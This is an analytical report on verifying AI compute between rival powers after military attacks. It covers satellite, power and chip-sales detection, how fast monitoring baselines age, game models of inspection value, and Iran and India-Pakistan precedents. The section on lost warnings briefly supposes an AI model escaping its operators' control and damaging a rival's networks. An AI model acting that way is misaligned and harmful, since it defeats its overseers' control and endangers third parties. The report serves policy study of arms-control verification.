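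AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, so no board would vote to find an attacked AI power in breach for closing its data centers to monitoring. Its rival's main response would be to close its own data centers, just as the United States answered Russia in kind. That threat would deter the attacked state only if it valued what it learned from monitoring the rival. A state that was well ahead in AI might decide it had less to lose by giving up that access.

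Leaving is also a less serious step when there is no settled treaty. Iran has stayed in the NPT through two wars, at least partly because withdrawing from a treaty with about 190 members would be a serious step. A new agreement between two governments would not have that standing. If an attack came in the first year, the governments might not have completed a baseline, and inspectors might never have verified how many chips the host had. UNSCOM had roughly this problem with Iraq's biological weapons.

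### Two forecasts

Suppose two AI powers agree to exchange declarations, admit inspectors and install monitoring devices, and one then covertly sabotages the other. The victim might need weeks to establish that it had been attacked. Meanwhile it would probably delay visits to the affected data center, citing repairs, and remove any device that could have let the attacker in. It would have reasons to keep the sabotage secret, since disclosing it would frighten customers and show the attacker what had worked.

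The nearest nuclear example is Karaj, where Iran removed the cameras from the damaged workshop but let inspectors keep working elsewhere. As a rough guess, an attacked AI power would be more likely than not to do something similar at the affected site, and there is about a one in ten chance that it would end the whole monitoring arrangement. That chance would be higher if investigators found that the attacker had got in through the monitoring equipment.

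An open strike would leave no doubt about the attack and would make the victim fear another. Within days, the victim would probably (about an 80% chance) stop inspections and live measurement at its most important data centers, including those the missiles had missed, because it would move its surviving work there. Formal withdrawal is less likely, perhaps a 25% chance, since Iran and Russia both found that they could withhold nearly everything while remaining in their treaties. The victim might well keep the incident channel open and continue to publish some totals.

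These numbers are judgments based on a handful of nuclear cases, and they could change a good deal depending on who attacked. If a third country made the strike, the victim would have less reason to shut out its monitoring partner, unless it believed the partner had helped, as Putin said NATO had helped with Ukraine's drones. The forecast for an open strike is also more reliable for the first weeks than for the first year. Iran let inspectors back into nearly all its undamaged sites within eight months of the June 2025 war. An AI power with foreign customers might reopen its ordinary commercial data centers even sooner, but it would have much less reason to reopen the ones where it was training its next model.

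## What can be learned about a rival's AI compute without its cooperation?

If a country closed its AI data centers to monitoring, a rival could still find most of the largest ones and estimate their electrical power, usually to within a factor of about 1.4. The rival could make a rougher estimate of how many chips the country had from those power figures and records of chip sales. It would learn much less about what the chips were computing or how capable the newest models were, and its knowledge of capability would go out of date fastest.

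### How big is a site worth finding?

Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same performance. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s alone draw about 70 MW, and that servers and network equipment raise the total towards 150 MW. Estimates differ depending on how much of this equipment they include, and about 130 MW is a reasonable working figure.

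*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a data center must be for each detection method to fail. It estimates that 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 MW. The table is based mainly on its comparison of data centers with ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | Big cryptocurrency mines |
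| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building | Cryptocurrency mines, some factories |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably missed some Chinese and company-owned sites. A government could look at a thousand buildings one by one. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and a cluster of that size fits in a 12-metre container.

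The largest sites far exceed these sizes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of power for computing equipment. The biggest, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 MW.

Chips also do more computation per watt every year, so a given amount of compute gets easier to hide. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40 per cent a year. At that rate, the power demand of a fixed amount of compute would fall from 130 MW to about 47 MW in three years and to 10 MW in about seven and a half. If the improvement sped up to 60 per cent a year, it would fall to about 32 MW in three years and to 10 MW in about five and a half.

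This is mainly a problem for a rival that wants to enforce a fixed limit on compute. A rival that fears being overtaken has an easier job, at least for now, because the leading sites are getting bigger. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts estimate computing power from a photograph. They usually start with a tip from the news, a permit or a company announcement, then look for a large building with cooling equipment outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. They identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so they can estimate the power from the cooling capacity. They then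 divide that by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need to estimate the number of chips.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts saw seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Estimates are not usually this close, but Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

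Mistakes can be much larger if the analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that a big flat-roofed building surrounded only by loading bays is probably a warehouse, and that even very large data centers may look too generic to find without a lead. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of an automated classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Four sites is a tiny sample, and intelligence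 agencies may have better tools. Epoch AI, working mostly from public sources, estimated on 3 December 2026 that it had located 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

Photographs can sometimes show whether a building is in use. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, Epoch AI judged that a building at a site in Virginia was operating because its moving fans had left coloured streaks in the image. After an air strike, the attacker could use signs like these to tell whether a damaged site was running again.

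Infrared images show the heat a site gives off. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, released an image of a bitcoin mining company's large site in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show cooling systems and substations operating. Heat shows that a lot of electronics is running, but heat alone doesn't distinguish an AI data center from a bitcoin mine, because both produce a lot of it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW.

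### Electricity

A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas an office draws less when people go home. Anyone with a utility's records could therefore search for large, steady loads. The search would also turn up smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and big hospitals, but a rival's greater difficulty is getting the records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that relies partly on electricity data, on the grounds that governments find it less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share. That may be true in peacetime, but a government that had just been bombed would be reluctant to reveal which power lines feed its data centers.

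A state could also generate power on site to keep it out of the utility's records, but generators are visible from the air. According to the Federation of American Scientists, photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the Colossus data center in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15. Residents complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines.

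Knowing exactly how much power a site uses would still leave its compute uncertain, because some chips are much more efficient than others. The New Carlisle site draws about 10 per cent more power than Colossus 2, a newer data center in Memphis, but by Epoch AI's estimates it has about 26 per cent less computing capacity. The uncertainty grows when an owner replaces old chips, because an observer who watches only the cooling equipment can miss most of the increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that between September 2026 and the third quarter of 2028, power at that site will rise by two-thirds while its computing capacity rises four and a half times.

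Electricity use can also reveal something about what the chips are doing, but only to someone with a meter at the site. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power demand rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a meter taking at least two readings a second could usually detect this rhythm. Monthly bills and satellite passes are much too infrequent to show it, and a host that had closed its data centers would not let a rival install a meter.

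### Chip sales and factories

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because very few companies can make the chips and several small sites may be able to train a model together. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Most of these companies' records are outside the country that bought the chips, so that country could not withdraw them after an attack.

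Epoch AI estimates chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million more to China without naming the owners, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

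The limit isn't very reassuring, since a million chips would fill ten clusters of 100,000. It also depends on the assumption that chips with a known owner aren't the hidden ones. That assumption is sensible for a criminal group or a rogue company, but much weaker for a government, which could order a well-known company to move its chips into an unlisted building the week after an attack. Sales records would still show how many chips the country had bought, but not where they were.

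China's growing production of its own chips makes these records less useful for the rival most likely to need watching. American analysts can't inspect a Chinese chip factory's accounts as they can Nvidia's. They can estimate the most a factory could make from the number of foreign machines it has imported, but the share of its chips that work is a commercial secret and greatly affects the total. Smuggled chips add further error to estimates of China's compute.

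### Permits, suppliers and builders

Local governments often publish many details about a data center before it is built. In the United States, backup generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and power. Applications may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Photographs taken before the roof goes on can also show the layout of the foundations, which may let analysts estimate how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

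Companies also have reasons to hide this information from competitors and neighbours. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes a farmer whose visitors wanted to buy his land for a "Fortune 100 company" they would not name. They offered to tell him a little about the project's purpose and size if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused.

Announcements can mislead in the other direction. The data center company Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a new site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined a satellite image from 3 April that shows unfinished foundations. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an analyst who believed the press release would have greatly overestimated the building's progress.

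Building records are most useful for sites planned in peacetime. A government that rebuilt in secret after an attack would not publish its building permits. It might still need transformers, chillers and generators from foreign suppliers, and a rival could get some warning from those suppliers' order books.

### People and communications

Human sources are the best hope of learning what a building's owner is doing inside it. An engineer can describe a new training method or say how well an unreleased model performs, neither of which is visible from outside. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence as the one layer of verification that might work without the other state's agreement, though they call its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties would find its results harder to verify. The diplomats who abstained in the 2011 vote on Syria's reactor had this complaint about other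 governments' intelligence.

Human sources also produce the most convincing false alarms, such as the weapons laboratories in Iraq that the informant Curveball invented. An honest source can mislead too. Someone who installs network cables may know that a hall has 50,000 chips but not what they are for. Smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk.

Intercepted communications may reveal little about a training run at a single site, because the heaviest traffic passes between chips inside the building. An eavesdropper would see downloads of data and software and an occasional upload of a saved model, which could look like any other company's traffic. The operator can remove even that traffic by disconnecting the training network from the internet. If the operator splits one run between distant sites, however, the sites have to exchange data continually over long-distance cables. Epoch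 AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Spreading out would make each building less conspicuous but give an eavesdropper more to find, even if encryption hid the contents.

Ground sensors can pick up vibration, noise or radio emissions, including from an underground site that satellites can't see. Someone has to place them near the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole country.

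### Deliberately hidden sites

Most of these detection figures apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that ordinary sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. A satellite would probably not detect the running cluster's heat, because currents would spread the warm water until the temperature change at the surface was smaller than natural variation. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 km of the cluster, usually inside the host's territorial waters. Construction would be much more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site would need.

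Repairs might also expose a data centre hidden on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Fixing many common faults requires someone to unplug a part or clean a connector, which is hard to do underwater. Teague and colleagues think an underground site would be easier to run, and a disguised industrial building easier still, because lorries and staff can come and go without attracting attention.

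### Combining the evidence

Analysts usually have more than one kind of evidence, and two weak signals can be much better than one if their errors have different causes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 listed buildings in a rival country secretly contain data centers. Satellite images flag 80 per cent of the hidden data centers and 10 per cent of the ordinary buildings, and power records flag the same proportions.

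Using images alone, the rival would flag 80 hidden data centers and 990 ordinary buildings, so only about 7 per cent of its suspects would be hidden data centers. If the errors in the two sources are independent, both would flag 64 of the hidden data centers and 99 of the ordinary buildings, raising that share to about 39 per cent. But the rival would miss 36 hidden data centers instead of 20, because both sources must flag a site for it to count as a suspect.

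But the errors may not be independent. A cold store has a big cooling plant and uses power steadily all night, so it can look like a data center both from above and in power records. If half of the 990 ordinary buildings that looked suspicious from above also had suspicious power records, there would be 495 false alarms alongside the 64 real sites, and only about 11 per cent of the suspects would be real. A government could exploit this overlap by putting its data center inside a working cold store.

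Shared errors are easy to overlook when one estimate is calculated from another. Epoch AI often calculates a site's power from its cooling equipment and its chips from the power, so a mistake about the cooling would make all three figures wrong but still consistent with one another. American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq in 2002, when several conclusions about chemical weapons all depended on the same tanker trucks. For OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's six estimates of the power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from models of the cooling and the chips, so their rough agreement is better evidence than agreement among six calculations from one photograph would be.

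### What stays out of sight

With all these sources, a rival could draw up a fairly good list of another country's large AI sites and their power. It could estimate a range for the number of chips, which would be wider for a country that makes its own. It could also tell which sites were growing, and often which were running.

A country would usually not know what a rival's data centers were running. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as only the "speculative" user of the Omaha site, although it knows the building's owner, cooling and approximate number of chips. If outsiders can't be sure which laboratory uses a data center in Nebraska, they are unlikely to know which model is being trained in one closed to inspectors. As Arnold warned, they could also miss an advance in algorithms. They also wouldn't notice someone copying a model's weights, its learned parameters,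 to another site.

Capability is partly an exception, because anyone can test a released model. As long as a country's developers keep selling advanced models, a rival can measure them for the price of a subscription. These tests show only the minimum the developers can do, since they may have better models they haven't released, and their government could stop the releases after an attack.

### How quickly does a baseline age?

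Suppose inspectors verified a country's chips and tested its best model the day before an attack, and the country then shut them out. For a while, its rival could update those findings by assuming that growth continued at the usual rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. The same month, the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

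| Time since the last inspection | Computing capacity | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times the baseline | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 2.6 times | 10 times |
| 17 months | 3.9 times | 26 times |

By November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium for seventeen months. If Iran's enrichment plants did stop in June 2025, that stock has not grown since. By contrast, an AI baseline of the same age, unless adjusted for the trend, would understate the length of tasks AI can complete by a factor of 26.

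The baseline becomes less useful over time because a rival doesn't know the exact growth rate for this particular country. If it did, it could multiply the baseline by the growth since then. Suppose the doubling time for task length could be anything from three to five months. After a year, task length could be anywhere from 5 to 16 times the baseline. If an estimate stops being useful once its high end is more than twice its low end, the capability estimate would stay useful for seven and a half months. If computing capacity could be multiplying by anything from 2 to 3.4 each year, the compute estimate would stay useful for about 16 months. These ranges are invented, but capability estimates probably do go out of date faster than compute estimates. A rival can also correct its compute estimate with new photographs.

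An attack makes the usual trend less reliable, because it may have destroyed chips and delayed the next model, or persuaded the government to put every surviving chip into one project. METR's measure also covers only part of what a rival would worry about, since most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, so an estimate based on programming could be badly wrong about military planning, for example.

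### Rebuilding an AI baseline

If the inspectors came back, they could recount the chips, as they could intact cylinders of uranium. Chips have the advantage that inspectors can check the count against an independent total from the manufacturer's sales records. Inspectors would need to count the chips at the main sites at about the same time, or the host could move chips from one site to the next ahead of them. The host could also blame the strike for any missing chips, as with Iran's uranium.

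Inspectors could calculate the most computing the host could have done during the gap from the number of chips and the gap's length. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach the lowest limit in about three and a half hours and the highest in about five months. A six-month gap would therefore be long enough to break any of the four limits, but inspectors could not tell from the chip count whether the host had done so or had used the chips to answer customers' questions.

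The training history might settle that, if the host had kept it. Developers' logs record which data and settings they used and when they saved the model. But the host can delete or rewrite the logs, and the chips would help only if they had stored their own records.

Model weights are even harder to account for. If inspectors had recorded a model's cryptographic fingerprint before the attack, they could check whether a file the host showed them was that model, but not whether it was the only copy. A little further training would change the fingerprint completely, so the host could have a much improved version that matched nothing in the inspectors' records.

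To estimate capability, inspectors would do best to test the current model rather than update their old estimate, because a new test doesn't depend on anyone's account of the months without inspections. The host would have to allow the test, and Scher and Thiergart identify confirming that the right model is being tested as one of the main difficulties. A government with a better model could offer last year's for testing.

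## What does lost visibility cost each side?

Lost visibility hurts an attacking state most when it can't decide whether to strike again. For the attacked state, the harm is greatest if it has rebuilt nothing, because its enemy may bomb it anyway.

### The value of an inspection

Suppose an attacker has bombed a rival's weapons programme and later wonders whether the rival is rebuilding it. To use invented numbers, the attacker would lose 30 by striking again, counting retaliation and diplomatic damage. If it waits and the rival is rebuilding, it will face a finished weapon and lose 100. If the rival is not rebuilding, it loses nothing by waiting. Assume for now that a strike always works.

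Let p be the chance that the rival is rebuilding. Without inspections, the attacker loses 30 if it strikes and expects to lose 100p if it waits, so it strikes once p exceeds 30 per cent. With perfect inspections, it would strike only if the rival were rebuilding, so its expected loss would be 30p. Inspections therefore reduce its expected loss by 70p when p is below 30 per cent and by 30(1 − p) when p is above 30 per cent.

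| Chance of rebuilding | Attacker's expected cost without inspections | With perfect inspections | Saving | What happens to an uninspected state that has rebuilt nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 7 | Attacker leaves it alone |
| 29% | 29 | 8.7 | 20.3 | Attacker leaves it alone |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 | Could go either way |
| 31% | 30 | 9.3 | 20.7 | Attacker bombs it |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 3 | Attacker bombs it |

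Inspections save the attacker most when the chance that the other side is rebuilding is exactly 30 per cent, where they cut the attacker's expected cost from 30 to 9. Even if inspectors missed one rebuilding programme in five, the expected cost at that point would still fall to 13.2, provided they never raised a false alarm.

The attacked state's position changes much more abruptly than the attacker's. As suspicion rises from 29 to 31 per cent, the attacker's expected cost rises by only 1, but a state that has rebuilt nothing goes from being safe to being bombed. At 31 per cent, 69 in every 100 states under this much suspicion would be innocent, and bombing all of them would still be the attacker's best choice given what it knew.

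### If the strike may fail

Suppose a strike has only a 60 per cent chance of working. If it fails against a rival that is rebuilding, the attacker loses 30 on the strike and still faces the weapon. Striking is then worthwhile only when p is above 50 per cent, and inspections save the attacker at most 15. If strikes worked 30 per cent of the time or less, bombing would never be worthwhile, so inspections would not help the attacker decide whether to bomb.

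An unreliable strike gives the attacker a reason to want inspectors afterwards. Suppose it bombs a rival that it knows is rebuilding, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the programme survived. The attacker's expected loss is 46 if it bombs again without knowing whether the first strike worked and 40 if it waits, so it waits. If inspectors could tell it whether the first strike had worked, it would bomb again only if the programme had survived, and its expected loss would fall to 28.

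The United States has had this difficulty in Iran. An early classified Defense Intelligence Agency assessment found that the June 2025 strikes had not completely destroyed the three sites and left much of the material buried but intact, according to ABC News (2026). The second war didn't change the estimates much. In May, Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reported that American analysts still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, as they had the previous summer. The new attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets, so the similar estimate is weak evidence about how well bombing works against nuclear sites.

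### Preventive war under uncertainty

A government chooses whether to rebuild, but the calculation so far treats rebuilding as a matter of chance. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that decides whether to invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its adversary can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its adversary with a finished weapon. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

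The same reasoning changes the value of inspections in the example above. The rival would always rebuild if the attacker never struck, but would gain nothing by rebuilding if the attacker always struck, which would make the strikes pointless. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. The chance of rebuilding settles at 30 per cent, where the attacker does equally well by striking or waiting. If rebuilding costs the rival 10 and a weapon is worth 40 to it, the attacker strikes three times out of four, and 70 per cent of its strikes hit a state that has rebuilt nothing. Perfect inspections would also deter the rival from rebuilding, because it would know that it would be caught. The attacker's expected cost would then fall to zero, not 9.

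After an attack, everyone knows that the programme existed, but how far it has recovered is uncertain. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Bas and Coe study this kind of uncertainty, assuming that a state is trying to get a new weapon, that chance determines when it succeeds, and that nobody can enforce an arms control agreement. They find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and lasting. Because governments act on what they expect, they sometimes attack when no shift was coming and sometimes wait when one is. In their view, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to protect its nuclear monopoly after 1945 partly because it expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did. They also find that governments are readier to fight now if they expect to have to fight later, as two countries that have just been at war probably do.

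*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) offers a later model, in which the observing state follows a programme's progress imperfectly over time and attacks once the weapon seems imminent. Bas and Coe tested the model on 219 cases, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of cases where intelligence estimates put success less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent of the others. The difference fits the model, although a government that wants a war may also prefer alarming estimates. The low rates suggest that most governments need far more than a 30 per cent chance before they bomb, or that they doubt bombing would work.

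Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. With the invented numbers and a 40 per cent chance that a rival is rebuilding, an attacker without inspections always strikes, and no rival gets a weapon. With inspectors who miss one programme in five, it strikes 32 per cent of the time, and 8 per cent of rivals finish a weapon. Inspections therefore lead to fewer wars but more weapons. The attacker still prefers them because its expected loss falls from 30 to 17.6.

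Uncertainty can also prevent wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on shifts in military power, finds that models predict too much war when they assume states know what shifts are coming. In the example, an attacker that sees a 20 per cent chance that any given rival is rebuilding attacks no one, whereas with perfect inspections it would bomb the one in five that is. Lost visibility makes a strike more likely only when suspicion is already fairly high.

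### Was Iran bombed by mistake?

The second war against Iran looks at first like the mistaken attack these models predict. When it began on 28 February 2026, an American official said Iran had started "rebuilding" all three sites the United States had bombed, according to AFP's *Iran was 'not serious' about doing a deal* (2026). A week earlier, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, had said Iran was probably a week away from having bomb-making material. In FactCheck.org's *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (2026), experts said it would more likely take months. One of them, Emma Sandifer of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said that "accurate information is scant" without the IAEA's monitoring.

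Satellite images from January showed repairs at Natanz and Isfahan, but some experts thought Iran was only assessing the damage. In March the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate in writing that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability (Hall and Schneid, 2026, *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*). She left that passage out when she read her statement aloud, and said in the hearing that Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage and still intended to restore enrichment (Al-Monitor, 2026). These statements can all be true, since Iran could clear rubble and intend to enrich uranium again without having started to rebuild its enrichment capability.

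But if American intelligence had already concluded that Iran was not rebuilding, inspectors would have told Washington little new. American officials also complained about Iran's missiles, and Trump urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Responsible Statecraft (2026), which opposed the war, called the loss of oversight the war's "key context" but argued that the nuclear programme was mainly a justification for regime change. Inspectors' reports might have made Congress and allies less likely to accept that justification, but they could have prevented the war only if Trump had been willing to change his mind.

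### Costs the calculation leaves out

An attacker that can't see whether a state is rebuilding can't make a believable promise to leave it alone if it doesn't rebuild. The state may then expect to be bombed either way, which removes one reason not to rebuild.

Poor visibility also means that a deal requires a larger reward for compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state provides this reward and withdraws it if it detects cheating. If secret rebuilding is worth 20 to the rival and the monitor would catch it 80 per cent of the time, the reward must be worth at least 25. If the chance of detection falls to 50 per cent, the reward must be worth at least 40. The attacked state might welcome a larger reward, but a government that has just gone to war with it may not be willing to offer one.

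An attacked state that cuts off inspections is likely to lose sanctions relief, as Iran has, and foreign suppliers and investors may avoid it for as long as the sanctions last. Other states also stop giving it the benefit of the doubt. If inspectors had been at Natanz in January 2026, Iran could have shown them what the repair crews were doing. The state's offers in negotiations become less convincing too. An official told Davenport (2026), in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, that in the talks before the second war Iran offered to pause enrichment, accept monitoring and stop accumulating enriched uranium gas. But a promise not to add to a stockpile is less reassuring when nobody can check how big the stockpile already is.

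Other countries also lose, because most NPT members have no spy satellites and rely on the IAEA to tell them whether a neighbour is building a bomb. If Iran can keep inspectors away from its enriched uranium for 17 months and remain a member, its neighbours may doubt that they would get enough warning under the treaty, and some may want the ability to build nuclear weapons themselves.

They may also be harmed by a war they did not start. Iran answered the February attack by striking energy infrastructure and American bases in the Gulf. Hall and Schneid reported that oil rose above $100 a barrel several times, from about $67 before the war. The attacker's cost of 30 includes none of this, so an attacker that considers only its own costs will strike too readily.

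### Lost warnings about AI

If an attacked AI power shut out its rival, each might also miss warnings that both would want to exchange. For now, the United States and China have only a planned incident channel for such warnings. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", while the White House text refers to "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. Neither announcement specifies what information a warning must contain. On 12 November the two governments were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

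The channel is best suited to reporting accidents, because a government can still report one after it has closed its data centers to inspectors, but the other side may not believe the report. Suppose an attacked state's model escapes its operators' control and damages the attacker's computer networks. The attacker, expecting retaliation, might well mistake the accident for an attack. Logs from the data center could support the attacked state's account, but that state would have stopped sharing them.

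**Stolen models** threaten other countries besides the one that lost them, since a criminal group could use them against anyone. The victim may be the only government that knows about the theft. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the US–China dialogue could define red lines on model theft, but the Brookings commentary calls that too ambitious for the next phase. The victim could report a theft through the channel if both governments counted it as an incident. After an attack, though, the victim would probably suspect the attacker of the theft and say nothing.

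The two governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which could help each look for **dangerous capabilities** but would not tell either what the other had found. A company may announce such a finding itself, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when its Claude Mythos model found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences, but none were Chinese, and its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request. China at least knew the model existed. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and a related model. After an attack, it could also forbid such announcements, and a rival might then learn of a new capability only when someone used it.

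### When secrecy pays, and for how long

A state that has secretly rebuilt is usually better off staying closed, provided its rival's suspicion stays below the threshold for a strike. If a state has rebuilt nothing, it is better off open when its rival would believe a clean report. But if the rival would strike anyway, inspections can only help it find targets, and secrecy may prevent the strike by making it less likely to work. For example, an attacker that puts the chance of rebuilding at 40 per cent, and distrusts the inspectors' clean report, would strike if it knew where everything was but not if a strike had only a 60 per cent chance of success.

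Secrecy can also help a state bargain. In another paper, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme tend to come either early or when the state seems close to a weapon, and that late deals have to be more generous. A state might therefore keep its programme hidden to seem closer to a weapon than it is. But an enforceable late deal depends on the threat of immediate conflict, so a state that exaggerates its progress may get a war instead of better terms.

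Secrecy also harms the two sides at different times. The attacked state gains most from it in the first weeks, while it is moving and hiding what survived. Suppose secrecy is worth 10 to that state in the first month and its value then halves every three months, while lost trade and support set the state back a steady 2.5 a month. After six months, secrecy no longer leaves it better off. Inspections are worth little to the attacker at first if it believes the strike worked. If it puts the chance of rebuilding at 5 per cent just after the strike and adds two percentage points a month, the value of inspections rises in proportion, from 3.5 at the start to 20.3 after a year. Their value would probably rise faster with AI, because knowledge of a rival's models goes out of date within months.

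On these figures, both sides would gain if inspectors returned any time from about the seventh month, and the attacker would not be ready to strike again until after the twelfth. A new attack would undo this shared gain by giving the state new reasons to hide. The second war against Iran began eight months after the first.

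## Can monitoring be designed to survive an attack?

Monitoring is more likely to survive an attack if it reveals little to an attacker and if someone outside the host state holds a copy of the evidence. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, through several rounds of fighting, partly because the lists reveal so little. Sealed recordings or encrypted records could preserve more evidence, but the host would still have to release them, and they would not prevent an attack.

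### Lists that outlasted the fighting

After Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, Pakistan feared that India might bomb its enrichment plant. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that in 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer such a raid by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. On 31 December 1988 the two governments signed a short agreement, which *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) reproduces. Each promises to avoid "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear facilities, whether civil or military. Every 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its nuclear facilities.

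The agreement survived a crisis in 2025. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir that April, India suspended a 1960 treaty on sharing river water. Pakistan then claimed the right to suspend every agreement with India (The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations*). In May they struck each other's territory from the air for several days, but neither damaged a nuclear facility, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. On 1 January 2026 officials in Islamabad and New Delhi simultaneously handed over their lists of nuclear installations, the 35th exchange in a row (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026)).

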